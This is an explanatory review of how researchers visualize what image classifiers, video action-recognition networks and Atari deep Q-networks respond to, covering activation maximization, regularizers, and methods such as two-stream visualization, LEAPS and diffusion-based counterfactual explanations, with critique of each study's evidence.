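# Visualizing what video networks and deep Q-networks have learned

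## How image classifiers are visualized, and why most work has been on them

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Training sets the constants in these operations, called weights, by correcting them little by little on examples. Anyone who has a trained network can read every weight, but this is of limited help because there are so many. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has about 60 million, according to *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018). Visualization methods are more useful because they show in pictures what a network, or one part of it, responds to. Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional neural networks that classify photographs, and later tried them on networks that recognize actions in video and on agents that learn to play video games.

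The approach has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the work on artificial networks as the same search for a preferred stimulus. Researchers studying a network have a large advantage over physiologists because they can compute exactly how the response would change if any pixel of the input changed slightly.

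A convolutional network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small filters across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and an activation function sets negative totals to zero. The results for each filter form a new grid, called a feature map. Pooling layers shrink the maps, typically by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier ones, so each of their outputs depends on a larger patch of the photograph. Finally, fully connected layers combine everything into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

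Researchers usually call the thing they visualize a unit. A unit may be a single neuron (one filter at one position), a channel (one filter at all positions), an output such as the score for "bell pepper", or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Researchers visualize directions because a single neuron can respond to an odd mixture of things. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, gives the example of a neuron in Google's classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Current work often gets its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing.

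### Dataset examples, activation maximization and attribution

The simplest method is to run a collection of real images through the network, record how strongly the unit responds to each, and display those with the strongest responses, called dataset examples. For a convolutional channel, the researcher can also crop each image to the patch that produced the peak response. The displayed images are all real inputs, and the researcher can look at images that produce moderate and weak responses too. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The nine top images usually displayed may show only one of several kinds of input that activate the unit, and the collection may not contain the most informative image.

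Activation maximization generates the input instead. Starting from random pixels, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image step by step to make the chosen unit respond more strongly. If the unit depends only on the bird, nothing in this process adds a branch to the picture. Dataset examples and activation maximization are together called feature visualization, and each can be used to check the other. In *Feature Visualization*, ordinary activation maximization on one GoogLeNet unit produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. A second run generated several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. These images all showed fur, but some had no eyes. The dataset examples were also consistent with a unit that responds to fur, and they included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to a dog's coat to activate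 the unit.

Attribution takes one input and divides the network's output among the parts of that input, or among the hidden activations it produced. The quickest method uses the gradient. It computes how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes, and draws the sizes of these derivatives over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus instead slid an opaque rectangle across a photograph and recorded the change in the prediction at each position. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) point out in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that saliency methods need an existing input, so they can describe only situations that somebody has already collected, whereas a generated input can show a situation that nobody has encountered.

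### The objective, and why a free search yields noise

Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximization in 2009 as an optimization problem. With the penalty that later work added, it reads

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is the input and a(x) the activation of the chosen unit. R(x) is a regularizer, a penalty that grows as the input becomes rough, extreme or unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. No formula gives x* directly for a deep network, so the program climbs toward it by gradient ascent:

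x ← x + ε ( ∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x )

Each step runs the image through the network, uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the activation with respect to every pixel, subtracts the derivative of the penalty, and adds a small multiple ε of the result to the image. Training works similarly, but it adjusts the weights while the examples stay fixed. The process stops when the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of steps, which was 1,000 in the experiments in Zhu and Cangelosi's *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025). It can end at a local maximum. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in practice, runs from different random starts often produce similar images, which hides the variety of inputs that activate a unit.

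For an output unit there is a further choice, between the logit and the probability. Softmax computes the probability of class k from the logits z as

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and so the search can raise pₖ without raising zₖ, by pushing the other logits down. Take two classes with logits 2 and 0. The first has a probability of 0.88. Lower the second logit to −3 and that probability becomes 0.99, though the evidence for the first class has not moved. The authors of *Feature Visualization* got better pictures from logits. They give this as the standard explanation, and offer as an alternative that softmax may simply be harder to optimize through. Nguyen and colleagues see a case for the probability all the same: an image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" tends to excite "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike, and only an objective that compares classes brings out what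 is particular to one of them.

With λ at zero, the result is usually noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that CaffeNet, a replica of AlexNet, classifies as a bell pepper but that is unrecognizable to a person. This happens partly because a(x) contains no reward for resembling a photograph, and photographs make up a tiny share of all possible inputs. The number of pixels also matters. For small changes, the gain in activation is roughly the sum, over every number in the image, of its derivative times its change. Tiny adjustments to each number, all in the direction that increases the activation, can therefore add up to a large gain without forming any shape. Starting the same process from a real photograph leads to an adversarial example, such as a slightly altered picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

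The network's architecture also adds noise. Pooling layers, and convolutions that move more than one pixel at a time, pass the gradient back unevenly. Some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, so each update contains a faint checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the cause of the noise and says the rest is not fully understood.

### The usual remedies

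Smoothness penalties reduce the noise directly. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and a squared (L2) penalty on pixel values keeps a few of them from becoming extreme. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect and needs no formula for R. All of these methods also suppress edges that the unit really responds to.

Jitter takes even less compute. The image is randomly shifted, rotated or rescaled before each step, so only patterns that activate the unit despite all these small changes can build up. *Feature Visualization* reports that even a little jitter is very effective for photographs.

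With a Fourier parametrization, the program describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. The strengths are scaled so that broad structure changes faster than fine detail. The maxima of a(x) stay the same, but gradient ascent reaches different ones. Zhu and Cangelosi combine this parametrization with jitter. In each iteration, they turn the wave strengths into an image, transform the image at random, measure the activation and backpropagate the gradient to the wave strengths.

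The strongest constraint short of real images is a generative prior. The researcher trains a generator G to turn a short code h into a realistic image, then searches for the code that makes a(G(h)) largest. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that takes codes of 4,096 numbers. They judge its images the most natural among those from the seven methods they compare, though they grant that this judgement is subjective. The viewer cannot be certain whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator.

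From no constraint at all, through these remedies, to a search among real photographs runs a single scale, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, have put the trade-off along it into a formula. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images. A display of all images whose activation exceeds some threshold amounts to cutting p off at that threshold. Strong responses are rare, so most of the survivors sit just above the cut, and a small move of the threshold can swap many of them and change the apparent meaning of the unit. Zhou and colleagues propose to sample from

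q(x) ∝ p(x) exp( β a(x) )

which favours strong responses by degrees. They prove that, at the same average activation, q never strays further from natural images than the cut-off version does, when Kullback-Leibler divergence is the measure of distance. Ordinary activation maximization fits the same scheme. If R(x) were exactly −log p(x), then x* would be the single most probable point of q, with β equal to 1/λ. Practical regularizers are crude substitutes for −log p(x), and a single peak may be unlike most of the distribution around it.

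The older methods are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) uses the L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualize features from a sparse autoencoder. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualization to diffusion models, which generate images. For one feature, both the visualization and the dataset examples contained human figures.

In classifiers of photographs, the visualized features change with depth in a fairly consistent way. In MobileNet, a small convolutional classifier, Zhu and Cangelosi found edges and fine stripes in the early layers, then honeycombs, grids and spirals, and in the late layers fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. Convolutional classifiers are easier to visualize even than other image networks. When Zhu and Cangelosi visualized a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and passes information between all of them, the pictures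 were more diffuse and had no clear outlines.

### A video network and a deep Q-network

A video network takes a clip, a run of consecutive frames, and returns a score for each action on a list. Billiards, for example, is one of the actions in UCF-101, a standard test collection. Video networks handle time in several ways. *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2014) describes a network with one branch for still frames and another for optical flow, a field of arrows showing the apparent motion of each pixel between two frames. The network combines the two branches' scores at the end. A 3D convolution uses filters that cover several frames as well as height and width. Video transformers cut the clip into small blocks of space and time.

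A deep Q-network (DQN) plays a game, and is usually tested on a set of more than 50 Atari games run in an emulator. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard arrangement. The input is a frame stack, which consists of the last four frames, converted to grey and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. One frame shows where a ball is, and comparing it with the earlier frames shows where the ball is heading. The input passes through three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, which lead to one output for each action the game allows.

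Each of those outputs is a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect after taking that action in the current state. Later rewards count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor slightly below one (0.95 for the agents of Rupprecht and colleagues). The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. A value function estimates the total discounted reward from a state onward, and when a DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, that Q-value serves as a value function.

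Nobody labels the frames with correct moves. After each action the training program observes the reward r and the next state s′, and corrects the network so that Q(s, a) moves toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

that is, toward the reward just received plus the network's own discounted estimate for the best action a′ in the next state. The network learns to predict reward, and it may keep no trace of things on the screen that do not help with the prediction.

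| | Image classifier | Video network | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical input | one colour photograph, 224 × 224 | eight colour frames, 224 × 224 | four grey frames, 84 × 84 |
| Numbers in the input | 150,528 | 1,204,224 | 28,224 |
| Outputs | a score per kind of object | a score per action class | a Q-value per possible move |
| Usual training signal | labels | labels | rewards from the game |

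The clip in the table is eight times the size of the photograph, so each step of activation maximization takes more computation and noise can form in more places. But size is not the main obstacle, since DQNs are hard to visualize even though the Atari stack is less than a fifth of the photograph's size. Rupprecht and colleagues found that the standard methods, with all the typical regularizers, produced images far from any valid game state on their game-playing agents.

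### Why the work gathered on photographs

Activation maximization on an image classifier produces a still picture, which an author can print and a reader can judge at a glance. On a video network it produces a clip, which must be played or printed as a strip of frames from which the reader reconstructs the motion. The stack of four frames that a deep Q-network takes as input is also awkward to show, because the frames are nearly identical and part of the information is in the small differences between them. Researchers who studied an agent for the platform game CoinRun in detail avoided this problem by using one that takes a single frame.

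Photographs are also varied. A network that must tell a thousand kinds of object apart, in any light and from any angle, needs filters for edges, textures and parts, which people recognize on sight. A DQN trains on one game, with a few figures against much the same background. Such and colleagues looked at the first-layer filters of agents from several training methods and sometimes found edge detectors, though never as crisp as those of vision models. They suggest that Atari games lack the visual complexity of natural images. The standard regularizers also suit photographs better. Smoothness is a reasonable first assumption about photographs, but in Pong or Breakout the right move depends on the ball, which is so small that a penalty on fine detail tends to remove it.

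The names of image classes also make their visualizations easier to check. Anyone can see whether the picture for "ladybug" shows red with black spots, as it did in all four networks that Zhu and Cangelosi tested. A DQN output may have a name, such as "left", but there is no agreed picture of a moment when moving left leads to a high reward. Video action classes fall somewhere between. "Billiards" suggests a green table as much as a movement, so a recognizable picture doesn't show whether the network responds to the motion at all.

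An object in a photograph, such as a ladybug, is still the same object if it shifts ten pixels to the left. Convolution, which applies the same filter everywhere, and jitter both rely on this. In a game, ten pixels can be the difference between a hit and a miss. In a video, a shift between frames is motion, which is part of what the network has to recognize, so jittering each frame independently would add motion that wasn't there. These explanations follow from how the methods work, but nobody seems to have measured how much each one contributed to researchers' focus on image classifiers.

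The availability of models and software is a better documented reason. Training a large vision network can take weeks on powerful processors, so the makers of the common software frameworks (Caffe, TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch) published collections of trained models. Such and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this practice was much less common for game-playing agents, partly because a trained Atari agent has few further uses. They released agents for 55 games and connected them to Lucid, an existing library for feature visualization. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe work on the internals of video networks as limited, which they attribute to high computing costs and a lack of dedicated tools. Their toolkit gives access to more than 75 image and video transformers. A lack of tools cannot be the whole explanation, however, since the synthetic inputs that Such and colleagues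 generated with Lucid for a DQN's Q-values were still uninterpretable.

### How large the gap is, and where research is now

Much of the evidence that few people have visualized video networks or agents comes from researchers who had some interest in being early. *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (2018) claims the first visualization of the hierarchical features in a deep motion network, four years after the two-stream design appeared. Rupprecht and colleagues wrote in April 2019 that they could find no earlier use of activation maximization on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from reward. They had missed the Atari Model Zoo, which presented synthetic inputs for a DQN and for Rainbow, a more elaborate variant, in December 2018. That work came only four months earlier and does little to weaken their broader claim that few people had worked on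 the problem. Such and colleagues also found much more visualization work on vision models than on agents, although they too had a new tool to justify.

Some papers say that most work has been on images, but fewer have counted the studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 27 studies that used images and 8 that used video. This is consistent with the claim, but medicine relies heavily on still images such as X-rays, so the ratio may not carry over to other fields.

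There is now plenty of research on explaining agents, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers more than 250 papers. But many kinds of explanation don't examine the inside of the network, and work that does is still scarce. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists sparse autoencoders and network dissection, which matches units to named visual concepts, among the methods not yet applied to agents.

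Interpretability research has also shifted its focus away from photographs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) traces mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a network, to work on vision models, and describes how the rise of transformers drew much of the wider field's attention to language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and attributes the demand to large language models. Recent reviews reflect this shift. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) covers language models, vision transformers, generative transformers and models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, and includes other architectures only where they are relevant to method. *Understanding AI from the Inside*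 (2026) treats the visualization of convolutional filters as part of the field's history.

Since work on language models doesn't depend on pictures of what excites a unit, this shift suggests that shared tools and wide deployment seem to do more to sustain a field than results that are easy to print. Joseph and colleagues credit the progress on language models to robust tools and public weights, and say that vision has lagged partly because it lacked them. Zhou and colleagues add a technical reason. Text comes in discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers can tie a unit's meaning to them. Images are continuous, so they have no such definite units. Video clips and game screens share that difficulty. In March 2026, *DreamReader* (2026) still described the toolkits for vision and multimodal models as newer and less unified than those for language, and the one it names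 for video is Prisma.

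## Generating the video that most excites a unit

Applying activation maximization to a clip instead of a photograph also requires deciding how much the picture may change from one frame to the next. Christoph Feichtenhofer, Axel Pinz, Richard Wildes and Andrew Zisserman built their method around this decision in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (2018). They worked mainly on a two-stream network trained on UCF101, a dataset of clips showing 101 kinds of action. In this version, the branches for still frames and optical flow merge at the last convolutional layer, called the fusion layer, instead of at the final scores.

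### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses a unit. Feichtenhofer and colleagues chose channels and summed each channel's activation over all positions. The choice of layer matters because a channel before the fusion layer belongs to one branch, so it can show an appearance or a movement but not how the two combine. A channel in the fusion layer receives input from both branches, from a limited patch of the frame. Units in the fully connected layers and the outputs depend on the whole input.

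Next, the program uses random numbers to create a colour image for the appearance branch and a series of flow fields for the motion branch. The finished visualization has the same two parts, so the viewer has to combine the still image with the motion.

The objective extends the one for photographs:

x* = argmax [ a(x) / (ρ² â) − λ₁ R_B(x) − λ₂ R_TV(x) ]

In the first term, a(x) is the unit's activation, ρ is the size of the patch of input on which the unit depends, and â is the highest activation the unit reached on a validation set. Dividing by ρ² and â brings units from different layers onto a similar scale. R_B penalizes extreme values. It raises the magnitude of each pixel to the third power, adds up the results, and rules out any pixel beyond a fixed cap. R_TV penalizes roughness, with separate weights for space and time:

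R_TV(x) = Σ [ κ (Δₓ² + Δᵧ²) + χ Δₜ² ]

Δₓ and Δᵧ are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours in the same frame, and Δₜ is the difference between a pixel and the same pixel one frame later. The sum runs over every position, frame and channel. The spatial weight κ controls how strongly detail within a frame is penalized, and the temporal weight χ does the same for change over time.

If a pixel flickers 0, 1, 0, 1 over four frames, the three differences between successive frames are 1, −1 and 1, their squares add up to 3, and the temporal penalty is 3χ. If the pixel climbs steadily through 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, each difference is 1/3, the squares add up to 1/3, and the penalty is χ/3, one ninth as large. A single jump (0, 0, 1, 1) gives a penalty of χ. The search therefore favors a flicker over a gradual change only if the flicker raises the unit's activation by more than the extra penalty.

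Feichtenhofer and colleagues held κ at 1 and ran the search at four values of χ:

| χ | Cost of the flicker | Cost of the ramp | Their label | What the generated movement shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3.33 | slowest | gradual change, such as balancing a barbell |
| 5 | 15 | 1.67 | slow | the same directions, with more variation over time |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | fast | still more variation, with space and time weighted equally |
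| 0 | 0 | 0 | fastest | whatever sequence excites the unit most, such as pressing the barbell upward |

The program then searches for x* with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number in the input. It also jitters the input by at most the distance between two neighbouring positions of the chosen layer. Because optical flow is usually smoother than colour, the smoothness penalty has ten times as much weight in the motion input as in the colour input. Feichtenhofer and colleagues used no generative prior because they wanted to see the raw input that excites the network, not the closest match a generator can produce.

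The last step is to display the appearance input as an ordinary picture and the flow as a short video. In the video, red stands for horizontal movement, green for vertical movement and blue for the overall magnitude. The program stretches the values of each sequence to fill the colour range, which makes weak movement easier to see but speeds hard to compare between sequences. The published figures play when clicked in Adobe Reader.

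### What the two-stream network responded to

One channel in the fusion layer seemed suited to the class "billiards". With a strong temporal penalty, the generated picture contained several coloured blobs, and round regions in the flow moved in straight lines. Without that penalty (χ = 0), the movement burst outward in several directions and accelerated, much like balls hit by the white ball. The picture also gained a dark spot surrounded by skin colour, possibly a head, although the penalties on the appearance input had not changed. Feichtenhofer and colleagues take this as evidence that the channel links a particular appearance to a particular movement. A different random start can also change a generated picture, so several runs at each setting would have made the evidence stronger.

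Another channel, which seemed to fit "playing tabla" (the tabla is a pair of hand drums), shows why it helps to try more than one setting. When κ and χ were both 10, the generated video showed a skin-coloured blob moving sideways, like a drummer's swaying head. Without the temporal penalty, the drum and hands became clearer, and the flow oscillated rapidly where the hands would strike. Someone using only the smoother setting would have concluded that the channel responds to heads.

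Other fusion channels matched several classes at once, such as yo-yo and nunchucks, or a range of ball sports. In the fully connected layers, the generated inputs resembled whole scenes. The input that looked like "clean and jerk", in which the lifter stands with a barbell overhead, had a roughly vertical region beneath the weight, while the one that looked like "bench press", in which the lifter lies on a bench, had a horizontal region.

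Feichtenhofer and colleagues also used the generated inputs to explain the network's mistakes. The network labelled 15% of the cello clips as violin. The generated inputs for these two classes differed mainly in the angle of the instrument, so the network could plausibly mistake one for the other in a clip filmed from an unusual angle. The figure caption describes the cello as horizontal and the violin as vertical, which is probably a slip, since musicians hold them the other way round. The network also often confused brushing teeth with shaving. For both classes, the generated inputs showed a straight object moving near a face, without the details that distinguish a toothbrush from a razor. The researchers suggest training the network further on those details.

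The most surprising case involved "apply lipstick" and "apply eye makeup", two classes that look very similar. The network classified more than 90% of the clips in each class correctly. The flow generated for "apply lipstick" contained moving eyes, whereas the eyes stayed still for "apply eye makeup". People do keep their eyes still while somebody paints them, but this means that the network may recognize lipstick partly by eye movement, which has nothing to do with lips. Feichtenhofer and colleagues say that this presumably reflects a peculiarity of the dataset. They didn't test the explanation, for example by freezing the eyes in real lipstick clips and checking whether the label changed.

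### Speed invariance

Across the same four settings, movement in the layers before fusion kept its direction as χ fell but changed in magnitude. One channel, for instance, produced blobs that moved upward at every setting, with larger movements when there was no temporal penalty. All of these inputs excited the channel strongly. Feichtenhofer and colleagues conclude that the network has learned speed invariance, which would help it recognize running, for example, at different speeds.

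However, the experimenters set χ themselves, and a unit with no speed invariance at all could produce the same pictures. For example, a unit's activation might be proportional to upward speed. The search would then return slow upward movement with a high χ, because the penalty for faster movement would be too large, and fast upward movement with χ at zero. The direction would be the same in both cases, but the unit would respond four times as strongly at speed 4 as at speed 1.

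The temporal weight χ also controls speed only indirectly. Pixel values in the motion branch are velocities, so a patch that moves at a constant velocity adds nothing to the temporal term, however fast it goes. The term penalizes changes in the movement at a given place, such as when a ball arrives and leaves again. Faster balls cause larger changes, so χ limits speed, but it also affects how movements start, stop and turn.

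The finding about direction is better supported than the one about speed. The penalty doesn't distinguish up from down or left from right, so a preference for one direction must come from the unit. The results at the four settings of χ are a reason to test for speed invariance, but they don't show it. To show it, an experimenter would play a single moving pattern at different speeds and plot the unit's activation. Physiologists call such a plot a tuning curve, and it would be nearly flat for an invariant unit.

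### Priming the search with a real clip

The two-stream method relies on a network that receives motion as a separate input. Many later video networks process space and time together and receive only colour frames, so their input doesn't separate movement from appearance. Stergiou and Deligiannis proposed LEAPS for these networks in *Leaping Into Memories* (2023). It uses a real clip to guide the search, an idea they took from priming in psychology, where a cue such as a picture of a bed makes related memories easier to recall.

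LEAPS starts with eight frames of noise and a real clip of the target action, and minimizes

L = L_class + L_prim + r (R_coh + R_feat)

The first term falls as the network classifies the generated clip into the target class with more confidence. The second term is the priming loss. At each layer, the program averages every channel's activation over all positions and frames, once for the generated clip and once for the real one, and measures the distance between the two lists of averages. The averages don't record position or time, so the generated clip can match the real one's averages without copying its layout or timing.

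The temporal coherence term, R_coh, compares the network's last-layer activations at different moments of the generated clip. It pulls the activations of consecutive moments together and pushes those of other pairs apart until they reach a minimum distance, so the clip changes smoothly without standing still. When Stergiou and Deligiannis applied the term to every layer, the clip was almost a still image. Too large a χ would also keep the pixels almost still.

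The feature diversity term, R_feat, encourages features that the real clip lacks. It uses a second network, X3D-S, which Stergiou and Deligiannis call the verifier. The batch normalization layers in X3D-S store the typical mean and variance of each channel over the training clips, and the term penalizes a generated clip whose means and variances differ from the stored ones. This constrains the result less than a generator would, but it still brings in information about real videos. Both the priming clips and the verifier's statistics come from Kinetics-400, the collection of 400 action classes on which the networks were trained, although Stergiou and Deligiannis describe their method as needing no prior knowledge of the training data.

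To evaluate the clips, they counted how often the network under study, and then the verifier, assigned a generated clip to the intended class. For a convolutional network named X3D-M, the results were:

| Method | Recognized by X3D-M | Recognized by X3D-S |
|---|---|---|
| 3D DeepDream, an older image method adapted to video | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| 3D activation maximization | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| LEAPS, priming only | 73.4% | 59.8% |
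| LEAPS, priming and temporal coherence | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| LEAPS, priming and feature diversity | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| LEAPS, full objective | 90.3% | 82.5% |

The 33.2% is surprisingly low, given that the search was maximizing the output of X3D-M itself. With photograph classifiers, even a free search easily produces noise that the classifier labels with confidence. The penalties or the number of steps may have lowered the baseline's score, in which case part of the difference between the methods comes from tuning.

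The X3D-S column is a stricter test, since noise that exploits the quirks of one network should work less well on another. But the full objective includes statistics from X3D-S, so its 82.5% is not an independent check. In the priming-only row, X3D-S has no influence on the generated clips and still recognizes 59.8% of them. Adding temporal coherence, which doesn't involve X3D-S either, raises this to 65.6%.

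Even these figures are only a partial answer, because the real clip supplies class information. For salsa, for example, the search matches the activations of an actual salsa clip at every layer, so some of what X3D-S recognizes as salsa may come from the clip and not from what X3D-M has learned. An experimenter could estimate how much comes from the clip by priming the search with a clip from the wrong class and checking which of the two classes X3D-S recognizes.

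Results for other networks also suggest that the verifier affects the comparison. With priming only, X3D-S recognized 59.8% of the clips from X3D-M, which is in the same family, and 57.6% of those from Video Swin-B, a transformer. With the full objective, it recognized 82.5% and 74.3%. The gap therefore grew from about 2 points to about 8. With coherence but no feature diversity, the gap stayed at about 2 points.

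LEAPS applies to a wide range of networks. Stergiou and Deligiannis ran it on 16 variants, including several video transformers, and each network recognized between 78.0% and 90.8% of the clips generated from it. The clips for "throwing ball" and "eating spaghetti" centred on the objects, while those for "running on treadmill" and "dancing ballet" centred on the person and movement. One update took about two seconds on a 3D convolutional network, so the 2,000 updates for a clip would take a little over an hour. Doubling the number of frames to sixteen raised that network's recognition rate only from 86.7% to 87.0%.

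### Separating texture from motion

A LEAPS clip looks more like a video than the output of the older methods, but it doesn't show whether the network responds to what is in the frames or to how it moves. Li and Li (2025), in *Feature Visualization in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two for individual channels of networks built on 3D convolutions. They describe each frame of a generated clip as a distorted version of one still image:

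Vₜ(p) = I( p + Dₜ(p) )

Here I is the still image, called the static factor, and Vₜ is the frame at time t. Dₜ is a deformation field, which gives every pixel p a horizontal and a vertical displacement. To fill in a pixel of the frame, the program looks up the colour at the displaced position in the still image. If the still image has a white dot at column 10 and the displacement at column 13 is −3, the dot appears at column 13 of the frame. The still image is meant to hold the texture that the channel prefers, and the deformation fields hold the movement.

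Finding the still image I and the deformation fields Dₜ directly by activation maximization often failed to give a meaningful result, so Li and Li split the work into two stages. The first stage runs ordinary activation maximization for 1,500 steps, starting from 16 frames of noise, with small random shifts and changes of scale but no smoothness penalty. The second stage takes 2,000 steps to fit one still image and a set of deformation fields to the finished clip. Its loss combines the error in reconstructing the clip, a smoothness penalty on the still image, another on each deformation field, and a term that keeps the still image close to the first frame. Without that last term, the still image had no clear content and the fields were hard to interpret.

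Li and Li first tried the Fourier parametrization that works well for photographs. Waves in a clip vary over time as well as space, and their strengths cover a much wider range than in a photograph. A single set of fixed scaling factors did not suit every channel, and the clips contained visible artefacts, so they went back to changing pixels.

Li and Li applied the method to two action classifiers, I3D and C3D, and to a 3D VQ-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs video. Many channels seemed to prefer patches of texture that jitter in place, with neighbouring patches moving in different directions. In deeper layers, the movements became more complicated, varying in direction and size from frame to frame. They compare this with the variety of receptive fields in the mouse visual cortex.

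The jitter may come partly from the method. The first stage has no temporal penalty, so it resembles Feichtenhofer and colleagues' search with χ set to zero, which doesn't penalize the flicker 0, 1, 0, 1. The random shifts and rescaling discourage some noise, but they don't penalize rapid change itself. The second stage can reproduce a flicker only through movement, because I contains a single fixed colour at each position. To make a pixel alternate between black and white, the deformation field has to map it to a black position and a white one in turn. A channel that responded to flicker without any movement could therefore appear to respond most strongly to a jittering texture. Adding the temporal penalty to the first stage and varying χ would show which of these movements remain.

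Li and Li judged their results only by eye, explaining that there is no correct clip to compare with and that automatic measures of video quality are designed for natural footage. The second stage does not use the network, so the reconstructed clip may not excite the channel as the original did. They could have checked this by measuring the channel's activation on the reconstructed clip, then measuring it again with the deformation fields set to zero to see how much the movement contributed.

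### Video generators as priors

All of these methods build a clip pixel by pixel and use penalties or statistics to keep it plausible. Since 2024, researchers have also generated these clips with video diffusion models, which turn random noise into a clip by removing the noise in steps. These models have already learned how bodies and objects usually move, so the search no longer has to find plausible motion from scratch.

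In an early example, *Exploring Behavior-Relevant and Disentangled Neural Dynamics with Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) used a diffusion model to produce videos of behaviour that illustrate separate factors in neural activity recorded from the brain. A linear model estimated the value of every factor at each moment of the video. The objective rewarded variation over time in one factor and penalized variation in the others. Ordinary activation maximization rewards high total activation, which a still image may be able to produce, so an objective based on variation is worth considering for units that might respond to movement.

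*Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) applies a video generator to action classifiers, all versions of the Video Swin Transformer. It starts from a real clip and looks for a small, realistic change that would make the classifier choose another class. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and its goal is slightly different from that of activation maximization. The generator, Wan-I2V, receives the real clip's first frame and some starting noise. With the first frame fixed, the noise determines the rest of the generated clip. This is the generative prior used for photographs, with the noise in place of the code h.

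The search again has two stages. The program first adjusts the noise until the generator roughly reproduces the original clip. It then uses the classifier's gradient to change the noise further, until the target class scores highest. A style penalty keeps the colour statistics of each frame close to those of the original but doesn't depend on where the colours are, so things can still move. To keep the gradient from fading on its way back through the generator, the program starts with one denoising step and works up to 15.

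When Wang and colleagues left out the first stage and asked for "cheer" instead of "salute", the person stepped to the right before raising both arms. With the first stage, the person raised both arms without stepping. The classifier was 98% confident in both cases, so its score alone could not show that the step was unnecessary.

To check that the method could edit motion, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on simple shapes that move up, down, left or right. No single frame reveals the direction, so only a change in movement can change the label. The method turned a shape moving down into one moving left, right or up. On real footage, it exposed an error in the classifier. The clips generated for the class "kicking" showed somebody stepping backward and nobody kicking. When they looked through the training clips, they found that many show two people, one kicking while the other steps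 back to dodge. The classifier had learned to classify the step back as kicking. This is stronger evidence than the moving eyes behind "apply lipstick", because here the clips contain only the wrong movement and the classifier still labels them "kicking".

The generator also influenced the result. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the same clips used to train the classifier, which included many people stepping backward. The method would miss classifier errors that appear only in videos the generator cannot produce. The classifier's accuracy was only 54.2% over 60 classes, and a better one might not make this mistake.

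The method takes about two hours on an 80 GB A100 processor for a four-second clip. It is also hard to score, because the standard measures favor small changes, whether or not a person can learn anything from them. Wang and colleagues compared it with an adversarial attack that changes pixels directly, using a classifier of facial emotions. The attack changed the label in every case and their method in 99% of cases. On a common measure of similarity to the original frames, where 1 means identical, the attack scored 0.99 and their method 0.81. The attack also scored better on the other standard measures, although its changes were meaningless noise.

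In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) generated clips without gradients, aiming to excite particular regions of the human visual cortex. They used a model to predict the response. The model averages activations from V-JEPA 2, a video transformer, over space and time, then combines them linearly to predict the brain scan at each point. A region's score is the average of these predictions. The score is in effect a weighted sum of the transformer's activations, so maximizing it is close to maximizing a direction in activation space, although the activations come from several layers.

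The search works like selective breeding. Each candidate is a text prompt that combines choices for attributes such as subject, lighting and camera motion. A generator turns 20 prompts into two-second clips, the model scores the clips, and the prompts for the best 30% become parents. Each new prompt mixes attributes from two parents, with some redrawn at random. To save time, Tang and colleagues first ran 400 evaluations on still images, then fixed the best image as the opening frame and ran 200 more on prompts that describe movement.

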